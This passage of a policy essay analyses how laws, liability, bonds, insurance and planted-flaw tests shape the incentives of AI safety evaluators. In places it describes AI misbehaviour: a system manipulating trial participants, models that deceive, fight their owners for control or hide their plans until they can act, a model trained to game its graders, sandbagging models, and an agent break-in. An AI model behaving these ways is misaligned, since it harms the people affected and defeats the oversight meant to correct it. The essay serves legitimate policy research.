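California passed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, and after that only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. Audit firms may not retaliate against whistleblowing employees. A registered auditor could therefore lose its California business for careless work that had not yet hurt anybody.

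An earlier version of the bill banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only stops them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the developer can still go easy on it and apply the day after signing the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers.

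The other law, SB 813, was enacted in September, according to the legislature's record as reported in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), although Weil wrote in July that it had failed. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is only evidence that a court may consider. The version Weil describes would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards. Because developers remain exposed to lawsuits, they have more reason to want an accurate audit than they would if passing it protected them.

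SB 813 lets a state agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". By 2028, the agency must decide how to suspend them or end their designation. It has to consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and anything else that casts doubt on an auditor's competence. An inspector could find most of these faults before an accident happens.

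In the earlier illustration with d = 0.5, an evaluator saved 1 by being careless and expected to lose 0.9 as a result. If being caught also meant losing a designation worth about 2.2, slightly more than a year's profit, careful testing would be more profitable. But the state doesn't require anyone to hire a designated organisation, so a designation might be worth much less.

The groups that look for the worst dangers may also fall outside both laws. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, a voluntary test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon might not count. METR and Apollo Research could then keep doing the work they are best known for without registering.

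### Connecticut's pilot and the federal bill

Connecticut's scheme is the smallest. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot programme from July 2027, in which the state may approve up to five outside organisations to assess whether AI models meet standards for preventing harm. Weil says that their certification will help companies in court without protecting them completely. The limit of five could make approval valuable, as limits on competition do for a banking licence. But the state might hesitate to punish a careless organisation if doing so removed a fifth of the programme's assessors.

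| Law | Main dates | What an evaluator or auditor could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Nothing directly, since the fines are for developers |
| California AB 1405 | Registry required by 2029 | Its place on the registry and the right to do covered audits |
| California SB 813 | Rules on suspension due by 2028 | A voluntary state designation |
| Connecticut pilot | From July 2027 | One of up to five approved places |

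A federal law could matter more than all of these. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations that report to federal officials, according to Weil. An organisation that lost its licence would lose access to the country's most important clients. The Act was still a bill in September, when MLex (2026) quoted an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum who expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If Congress passes a law that requires comparable audits, developers may be able to satisfy Illinois law by following the federal rules instead.

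Regulators may be slow to use these powers because few people can audit AI developers. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to limit the number of suitable auditors, at least at first. Ordinary auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the required independence. The shortage makes it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor, but it also makes it harder for a state to do without a bad one.

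### Schemes that end on a known date

Neither the Illinois Act nor SB 813 has an expiry date, so neither creates an ordinary last period. An Illinois developer can keep the same auditor for as many years as it likes, which avoids the known final year that American audit partners face but gives developer and auditor time to become comfortable with each other.

Connecticut's pilot is temporary, so the organisations in it can expect a last period unless the state extends it. The Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations, which gives the organisations some reason to do good work until the end, since that might persuade the state to make the programme permanent. But all five would benefit from a permanent programme, including any that had been careless, so each has less reason to make the effort.

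Private contracts are often short. Apollo's engagement at OpenAI, for example, lasts four months. The prospect of another contract can still influence how an evaluator works in the final weeks, but it may lead the evaluator to focus on what the developer wants rather than what the public needs.

### What courts could do

A developer can already sue an evaluator that breaks its contract, for example by publishing confidential results. People harmed by a danger the evaluator missed are in a weaker position. The Illinois Act gives them no new right to sue, though it preserves their existing rights. Under SB 813, nobody is liable merely for falling short of a standard set under that law. A victim would have to rely on ordinary law and show that a more careful test would probably have prevented the harm, which is difficult.

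Even a successful lawsuit might recover little money, since an evaluator with 50 employees would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from a large accident.

Most policy advice is about protecting evaluators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues support them for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. The effect on incentives depends on who can no longer sue. Blocking lawsuits by developers makes it less risky to report a danger, but blocking lawsuits by victims would lower F, the extra penalty for a miss, and make carelessness more attractive. Brundage and colleagues seem aware of this, since they add that safe harbors should not leave a gap in liability.

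### Who would be left

The Illinois Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The state and its courts would survive an event of that size, so an evaluator that missed the risk could still be punished. Larger disasters would disable the three kinds of punisher at different levels of severity.

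| Result of the missed danger | The developer | State regulators | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, but the developer survives | Can stop inviting the evaluator | Can suspend it or strike it off | Can award damages |
| The developer goes bankrupt | Gone, along with its business | Can still act | Can still act |
| Governments ban advanced AI | Has nothing left to test | Can strike it off, but from a market that no longer exists | Can still award damages |
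| Government collapses | Gone | Gone | Gone |

After a ban, only a court could make an evaluator's position worse, and courts currently have the least experience with evaluators. If a state relies on registration and designation, it can punish an evaluator by withdrawing them, which works well after small accidents but stops working when the industry closes.

### Is a good name enough?

Weil traces the idea of private verifiers to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who calls his version "private governance". Supporters argue that private testers understand the technology better than officials do and that competition keeps them honest. A developer still has its products after a mistake is exposed, but an independent evaluator has little to sell except its accuracy, so it might never recover if caught approving a dangerous system.

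Weil accepts that fear of losing their reputation or licence gives verifiers some reason to be rigorous, but he thinks this is "likely to be overwhelmed" by developers' power to choose lenient verifiers. The illustration supports him for an evaluator that cares only about business, since even a small risk of losing a client for reporting a danger made carelessness profitable. If an evaluator misses a danger that ends the market, the miss is discovered too late for it to lose customers over it, so before then it can lose business only by reporting honestly.

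Brundage and colleagues, who include Weil and staff at METR and Apollo Research, do not rely on reputation alone either. They call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for research into other ways of paying for audits.

The disagreement is more about who should supervise the evaluators. Supporters of private verification want a government to license verifiers and remove those that are too lenient. Weil replies that the government would need enough expertise to question technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies, and that if it had both, there would be much less reason to hire private verifiers. He prefers to make insurers pay when the judgment is wrong.

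Weil underestimates how much an inspector can achieve by checking a sample. American accounting regulators don't audit every company, yet in Winn's experiment a high risk of inspection led auditors to plan more work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Weil's worry about expertise still matters, because a field of a few hundred people would have to supply both inspectors and evaluators.

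### Evaluators who would be careful anyway

Some evaluators, perhaps including many at nonprofits, may be commitment types, who would test carefully without any threat of punishment. They are most valuable where punishment is weakest, because their desire to prevent a disaster doesn't depend on whether a court would survive to punish them.

Outsiders have to judge which evaluators are careful by what they give up. Dave and colleagues report that a group of outside evaluators proposed minimum conditions for independent work in 2025, including rules on results-based pay and on when to withdraw from a case. Turning down such pay used to be a useful sign of care, because an evaluator that would never sell a lenient report loses less by refusing it than one that would. But Illinois and California are writing the same rule into law, so careless evaluators will have to follow it too. METR still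 stands out because it refuses payment, although it also depends on developers for access.

Developers could also drive committed evaluators out of the field faster than careless ones by dropping those that report dangers. Suppose half of all evaluators are committed and half are careless, and one system in five contains a danger. Committed evaluators always find it, and careless ones find it half the time. Developers drop an evaluator after one in four reports of danger, customers discover and punish one missed danger in ten, and an evaluator that is dropped or punished leaves the field. After 20 engagements, 36 per cent of the committed evaluators remain, compared with 49 per cent of the careless ones, so the committed share of the field has fallen from 50 to 42 per cent.

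If half of all missed dangers came to light, the committed share would rise to 63 per cent instead. If nobody could discover a miss before it caused a catastrophe, the share would drop to 37 per cent. Reputation can therefore select for honest evaluators for ordinary dangers and against them for the worst ones. New recruits would weaken this effect, as would funders who support evaluators dropped by developers.

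Government evaluators are better protected from this process. A developer can't put a state institute out of business, and officials' pay doesn't depend on pleasing developers. But where testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse access. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new models, according to Latham & Watkins. A government may also want its own AI industry to succeed, which could put officials who are committed to careful testing in conflict with their ministers.

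Some state institutes also lack the means to act on their good intentions. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten government institutes. In each, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tests of fraud and phishing, but they found no record of it running a model itself. An institute in that position may care a great deal about accuracy but be unable to repeat a test that another institute did badly.

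## Can the penalty be collected before a catastrophe?

A court cannot fine an evaluator after a catastrophe that has destroyed the court. Legislators could avoid this problem by charging the evaluator sooner, either after a smaller accident of the same kind or through a deposit taken before the work starts. They could also check the work without waiting for an accident. Economists and lawyers have proposed schemes of each kind, though mostly for developers, police officers or oil companies rather than for AI evaluators.

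The extended condition shows where each scheme could help. Careful testing pays when

c ≤ δ(1 − h) × Δ × [κV + (1 − κ)d(V + F)]

The court's penalty, F, does not deter the misses that end the market, which are a share κ of all misses. The fear of losing future business, V, is far too weak to deter them when carelessness adds only a small chance of such a miss.

### Charging for near misses

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests making AI owners pay heavily for accidents that resemble the catastrophe, in which a system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control. He argues that for every such disaster there should be many similar accidents that stop short of it, for instance because the system fails to hide its plans or is too weak to do lasting damage.

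Under his rule, owners would be liable however careful they had been, and would have to carry insurance. To set damages, a court would add a fixed sum to the harm done, then multiply the total by a fixed factor once for each of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

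Suppose the fixed sum is $1 million, the factor is 3 and an accident does $10 million of harm. If two conditions contributed, the owner owes $11 million × 3² = $99 million. With four conditions the owner owes $891 million, and with all eight about $72 billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, said he could see the rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

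Weil prefers a less mechanical method: punitive damages, which courts sometimes award beyond the victim's loss. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't recruit enough people honestly, manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil would make the company pay for their injuries and also for the risk that a system that would do this might have done something far worse.

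Weil gives an example of how large the award could be. Suppose that, when the company released its system, there was a one in 10,000 chance that it would kill a million people and a one in a million chance that it would kill all eight billion. The expected death toll is 100 + 8,000 = 8,100. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, that comes to $81 billion. Courts would divide this among the near misses that the company should have expected. If it should have expected ten, the award in each case would include about $8 billion, but if it should have expected only one, that case would include the full $81 billion. As far as Weil knows, insurance policies now top out at around $10 billion.

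The scheme therefore depends on how common near misses are. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable harm, but with only ten, punitive damages would probably not deter the most extreme risks. If the largest insurable harm is $10 billion, even 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover only $10 trillion, which is less than COVID-19 cost the United States.

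### Do the near misses come first?

In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan raised the main worry, that a very capable system might behave well until it could do something terrible and get away with it, leaving no smaller accident to sue over. Weil replied that some systems would try too early and fail, and others would care only about a narrow goal and not mind being caught. He added that the threat of liability works if developers merely expect near misses, so a successful rule might never produce a lawsuit.

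He also admitted that developers might learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that at least some dangerous behaviour appears first in a limited form, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen may cause no harm until the pathogen spreads.

The law is another obstacle. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to drop the malice or recklessness requirement, though a state legislature could. He cites Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued years ago that damages should rise when wrongdoers often escape liability. If victims successfully sue over one harm in four, for example, damages should be four times the loss. Judges have not adopted this idea, though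 it would change the law much less than charging for a catastrophe that never happened.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries would have to guess how closely an accident was related to a catastrophe, and that developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety measures. Hanson's formula would reduce the guesswork, but Weil objects that several of its eight conditions are matters of degree and that nothing justifies weighting them equally. After the Hugging Face break-in, a jury might have had to decide whether the monitoring was negligent and whether the agents had stolen anything, and with a factor of 3, each yes could have tripled the damages.

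### Would the bill reach the evaluator?

Weil argues that training and releasing such systems is abnormally dangerous, so courts should hold developers liable without proof of negligence. An evaluator does neither, so a victim would probably have to prove the evaluator negligent. But in most American states, according to Weil, a victim can collect the whole award from any liable party, which can then sue the others for their share. A developer that had paid for a near miss could therefore try to recover some of the money from an evaluator whose negligent report had reassured it.

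We can add near misses to the diligence condition. Let ν be the extra chance of a near miss when testing is careless, and d the chance that someone traces the near miss to the evaluator's work. A careless evaluator then also expects to lose δ × ν × d × (V + F), where we assume that an evaluator blamed for a near miss loses its business and pays F. The table uses the earlier illustration, with d = 0.5, V = 20 and a one in 1,000 chance that carelessness ends the market.

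| Near misses per catastrophe | Extra chance of a near miss (ν) | Penalty needed to make care pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 198 |
| 50 | 5% | 24 |
| 100 | 10% | 2 |

An evaluator that earns 2 per period could pay the smallest of these penalties. The largest equals 99 periods of profit, so the evaluator would go bankrupt before paying it in full, and raising the penalty further would make no difference.

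Near-miss damages might do more good through their effect on the developer. If a missed danger could cost the developer billions of dollars, it has much less reason to drop an evaluator for reporting one. That lowers k, the chance that an evaluator loses its client after an honest report, even if the evaluator is never named in court.

### Pay that a dishonest inspector forfeits

An inspector has nothing to lose in a known last period unless the employer has held something back. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) considered police officers and other enforcers who could take bribes. They proposed, in part, paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and holding back the extra money as a pension that a corrupt enforcer would lose.

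Suppose an officer works for two years and could earn 50 a year elsewhere. A bribe is worth 10, and the chance of being caught is one in five. An officer who is caught loses the bribe and the job. In the second year, the officer must earn at least 90 for honesty to be worth as much as taking the bribe. At that wage an honest officer gets 90, and a corrupt one expects 0.8 × (90 + 10) + 0.2 × 50 = 90. In the first year a wage of 50 is enough, because an officer caught then would also lose the extra 40 due in the second. The extra 40 therefore deters bribery in both years.

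The employer can recover the extra 40 by charging each new officer an entrance fee, as Becker and Stigler also proposed. An officer who pays 40 on joining and earns 50 and then 90 ends up with 100, the same as two years' pay elsewhere. The fee works as a bond that the officer gets back for good conduct.

A bond of size B appears twice in the evaluator's condition, because the evaluator loses it both when someone proves carelessness and when the market ends. The bracket becomes κ(V + B) + (1 − κ)d(V + B + F). Unlike a fine, a bond does not depend on a court surviving, because the evaluator has already handed over the money and nobody would be there to return it after a collapse.

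In the last engagement before a planned closure, V is zero. If every miss is survivable, d is 0.5 and there is no other penalty, the evaluator needs a bond of about 22 to make care worthwhile. If every miss ends the market, a bond of 11 is enough, because the evaluator loses it whether or not anyone discovers the mistake. Both figures assume that carelessness adds a 10 per cent chance of a miss. If it instead added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a market-ending miss and no chance of any other, the bond would have to be about 1,100.

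Even 22 is a lot for an evaluator that earns 2 per period. At the illustration's interest rate of 11 per cent, it would lose about 2.5 per period in interest, more than its whole profit. The holder could pay interest on the bond, but a small nonprofit would still have to raise the money.

In theory an employer could save on checking by making the penalty enormous, so that a tiny chance of losing everything would keep people honest. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* points out that ideas of fairness, and constitutional rules that punishment should fit the crime, stop governments from going that far. Evaluators also miss dangers through bad luck, and few people would work in a field where one such miss could ruin them.

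### What happened when Texas made oil producers buy cover

Oil drilling offers evidence about what happens when companies must show in advance that they can pay. Many American wells belong to small firms that run only one or a few wells, according to UCSD's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. If one of these firms pollutes groundwater and goes bankrupt, it can leave others to pay for the damage. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

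A 2001 Texas law required producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers based premiums on a company's safety record and its ability to pay environmental costs, according to an American Economic Association summary of the research. Boomhower (2019) used state records to measure the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Small firms produced less and did substantially less environmental harm. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and some expensive drilling that may have cost society more than it was worth stopped.

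This is better evidence than a model because firms' conduct changed when the law changed what they had to pay in advance. But part of the gain came from replacing small operators with large ones, which would have both benefits and drawbacks in AI testing. Requiring a large bond could drive out the small nonprofits and leave the work to big consulting firms that sell other services to the same developers.

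Governments also tend to set bonds too low. E&E News reported that New Mexico accepted a single $250,000 bond from any driller with 100 or more wells, which secures at most $2,500 per well. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that Texas collects bonds from oil companies before they start work, but that in one year 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy there and left many abandoned wells. Legislators who want to keep an industry alive may find it hard to require large enough bonds. Courts and regulators also survived the harm in Texas, so the case can't show how anyone would respond to a bond against a catastrophe that would end the market.

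### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on whether the world will end doesn't work, because the pessimist could never collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

At a real interest rate of 2 per cent, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years. Under these terms, if only money matters, Yudkowsky therefore expects to gain if he thinks the chance of the world ending is above about 35 per cent, and Caplan expects to gain if he thinks it is lower.

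An evaluator that declares a system safe is in Caplan's position and could back its report the same way, by paying when it issues the report and getting back a larger sum only if the world survives. The bet would reveal what the evaluator believes about the risk, but little about how carefully it had worked. Skipping the test changes the probability of catastrophe by only one in 1,000, so an evaluator that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely would accept the bet as readily after a careless test as after a careful one. For the bet to reveal carelessness, the repayment would have to depend on something more closely tied to the evaluator's work.

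### A fee before training begins

Trout would also collect money early, but from developers. He proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. The fee is due whether or not anything goes wrong, so collecting it doesn't require finding near misses or having courts that survive a catastrophe. He concedes that governments, like companies, could not pay for an existential disaster. The fee could discourage risky training, but it could not compensate anyone for such a disaster.

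The difficulty is estimating the risk. Trout suggests surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If most of the others are honest, an expert expects to earn the most by being honest too.

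This scheme could be useful for evaluators because it pays for honest judgment without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. But it rewards agreement, so experts who have all read the same careless report will share its mistakes and be paid for agreeing. Trout thinks larger payments would encourage experts to gather better information, and he wants heavy fines for collusion, though collusion might be hard to detect in such a small field.

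### Planting flaws for evaluators to find

The chance that carelessness leads to a real miss, Δ, is small when dangers are rare, and the chance that someone discovers the miss, d, may be smaller still. A supervisor can avoid both problems by giving the evaluator a system with a deliberately planted flaw, without disclosing it, and checking whether the report mentions it. The evaluator's expected loss from carelessness then depends on how often the supervisor plants flaws and how much more often careless evaluators miss them than careful ones.

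Suppose a careless evaluator misses a planted flaw 60 per cent of the time, a careful one misses it 10 per cent of the time, and any evaluator that misses one loses its business. If evaluators had no other reason to be careful, the supervisor would have to plant a flaw in about one engagement in eight to make care more profitable than carelessness. This figure accounts for careful evaluators who lose their business through bad luck, and it doesn't depend on the chance of a catastrophe.

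If an evaluator has left a deposit, planted flaws can also keep it careful in its last engagement. A deposit of 2.2 is enough if the supervisor always plants a flaw in that engagement, compared with 22 if the supervisor has to wait for a survivable miss to come to light.

A supervisor could instead ask a second evaluator to test the same system without telling the first evaluator. This needs no deception about the system, but it exposes carelessness only when a real danger is present. If one system in five contains a danger that careful evaluators always find and careless ones miss half the time, the supervisor would have to retest more than half of all engagements to get the same effect. Review by a successor, as in auditing, falls between these two methods because it works even on safe systems, but only if the file records what the evaluator did.

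Lukyanov's *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (2025) models a similar problem, in which a sender can lie and a receiver can pay to check. The sender does better to be truthful when the chance of a check times the future value of being found truthful exceeds the gain from one lie. In the model, a temporary punishment can deter lying as effectively as ending the relationship. That could matter in Connecticut's pilot, where the state might be more willing to suspend one of its few assessors than to lose it for good. The receiver also checks less often as the sender's record of honesty grows. This saves money but would be a mistake with an evaluator that is about to close.

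Researchers have already planted flaws in AI models, though to study auditing methods rather than to discipline evaluators. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Anthropic trained to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the systems that scored its answers. Four teams that did not know the aim tried to find it. The three with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, failed.

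In another trial, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably pick them out. Both trials suggest that a failed test may reflect poor access or weak methods as much as poor effort. If careful evaluators missed planted flaws half the time and careless ones 60 per cent of the time, careful evaluators would lose their business almost as often as careless ones, so no number of planted tests would make care profitable in the illustration.

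Planted tests would therefore work best for dangers that competent testers usually find, and when every evaluator has the same access. The supervisor would also need the developer's help to prepare the flawed system and deliver it like any other, and a developer that prefers a lenient evaluator might warn that evaluator. Nobody can plant a danger that no one has thought of, so an evaluator could pass every planted test and still neglect the unfamiliar dangers that may be most likely to end the market.

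### Paying inspectors who find nothing

A government that paid evaluators itself could also choose what to pay them for. It could reward those who find a problem, much as Becker and Stigler's other method gave enforcers a share of the victims' compensation. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that such rewards fail when the companies under inspection can see how good the inspector is.

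In their model, private regulators choose between thorough and superficial work, and thorough work costs 1 more. AI developers see the choice and then decide whether to develop safely. A thorough regulator catches an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, and a superficial regulator never does. The government can offer a bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe developer, or it can offer every regulator "vigilant" pay of 1.2 and take it back from any that miss an unsafe developer. The table gives the regulator's profit under each rule.

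| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, thorough work | Bounty, superficial work | Vigilant pay, thorough work | Vigilant pay, superficial work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because there the regulator's work changes what developers do. A thorough regulator deters developers from taking risks, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then gives up the expensive work, and the developers go back to taking risks. Under vigilant pay, the thorough regulator keeps its 1.2 because nothing got past it, while the superficial one loses the money. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* similarly argues that enforcers who earn a fee for each offender they detect may not watch closely, because strong deterrence would reduce their income.

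Vigilant pay must at least cover the extra cost of thorough work, and it must be higher if superficial regulators sometimes catch an unsafe developer by luck. If they do so half the time, the minimum rises from 1 to 1.33. Bova and colleagues warn against paying much more than necessary, because regulators would then slow developers down even when the risks were low. Even when the pay is set at the right level, some regulators in their simulations drift into superficial work once developers have become safe, as we would expect from the first row.

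The case against bounties depends on developers being able to tell a thorough regulator from a superficial one. An AI developer can partly tell, because it sees what an evaluator asks for and how long the evaluator stays. If it couldn't, it would have no reason to adjust its behaviour to the regulator, and a bounty above 1.67 would make thorough work profitable wherever developers were unsafe. These results come from a model, and nobody has tried either rule on AI evaluators.

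Vigilant pay increases what an evaluator loses when someone discovers a miss. Because it comes from a government rather than the developer, an evaluator doesn't risk losing it by reporting honestly. But the government still has to learn about the miss, and Bova and colleagues accept that it would need a strong monitoring body. For dangers that could end the market, that body can't wait for the harm to appear, so it would need to plant flaws or run retests to find out whose pay to withhold.

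### Insurers who hire the evaluators

An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money if the evaluator misses a danger, so it has reason to hire a strict evaluator. Having the insurer do the hiring would remove much of the pressure behind k, which was enough in the earlier illustration to make carelessness profitable.

Weil points to the origins of Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment would burn buildings down. Car insurers, who pay for crashes, still fund an institute that rates cars for safety. An AI insurer could likewise monitor the developer throughout the policy and refuse to renew it until the developer had fixed any problems it found.

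The arrangement weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion to lose, and a test costing $1 million would remove a one in a million chance of a $16 trillion disaster. The test is worth $16 million to the public but only $10,000 to the insurer, which can't lose more than it has, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. Weil concedes this, and says extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium at all. *Foom Liability*, a reply to Hanson's piece of the same title, calls for compulsory cover of $10 billion to $100 billion, but even with $100 billion of cover the test would be worth only $100,000 to the insurer.

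To narrow the gap, Weil wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones. This penalty could be collected before a disaster, but someone would have to show that the assessment was false, which again requires planted flaws or a second opinion. He also expects ordinary precautions to reduce extreme risks, but for evaluators, work on ordinary risks probably overlaps less with work on extreme ones.

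Another way to enlarge the pool of money is to make rival developers pay. Under American nuclear law, the owners of all other reactors can already owe a contribution after an accident at one. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the rest of the industry should cover the excess. Riskier companies would owe more, with risk judged from measures such as computing power and revenue.

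Each developer would then have a reason to care how well its rivals' systems had been tested, and might refuse to cooperate without strict outside audits. Developers could also take more risks if they expected others to share the cost, so Friedman would generally make the company at fault use up its own money first. He admits that the scheme would have little force if courts rarely found anyone liable. Developers would also pay only after the harm, so a disaster that destroyed the whole industry would leave nobody to pay.

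Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases in which insurers made an industry safer and others in which they underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout concludes that a broad requirement to buy insurance would be the worse option for AI. A narrow requirement could work better if it covered only catastrophic risks, led to a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and barred developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which is a reason for some caution, although he says it did not fund the research. A single insurer would at least end the competition to offer the easiest terms. It would also be the only customer for many evaluators, so how carefully they worked would depend heavily on what that insurer wanted.
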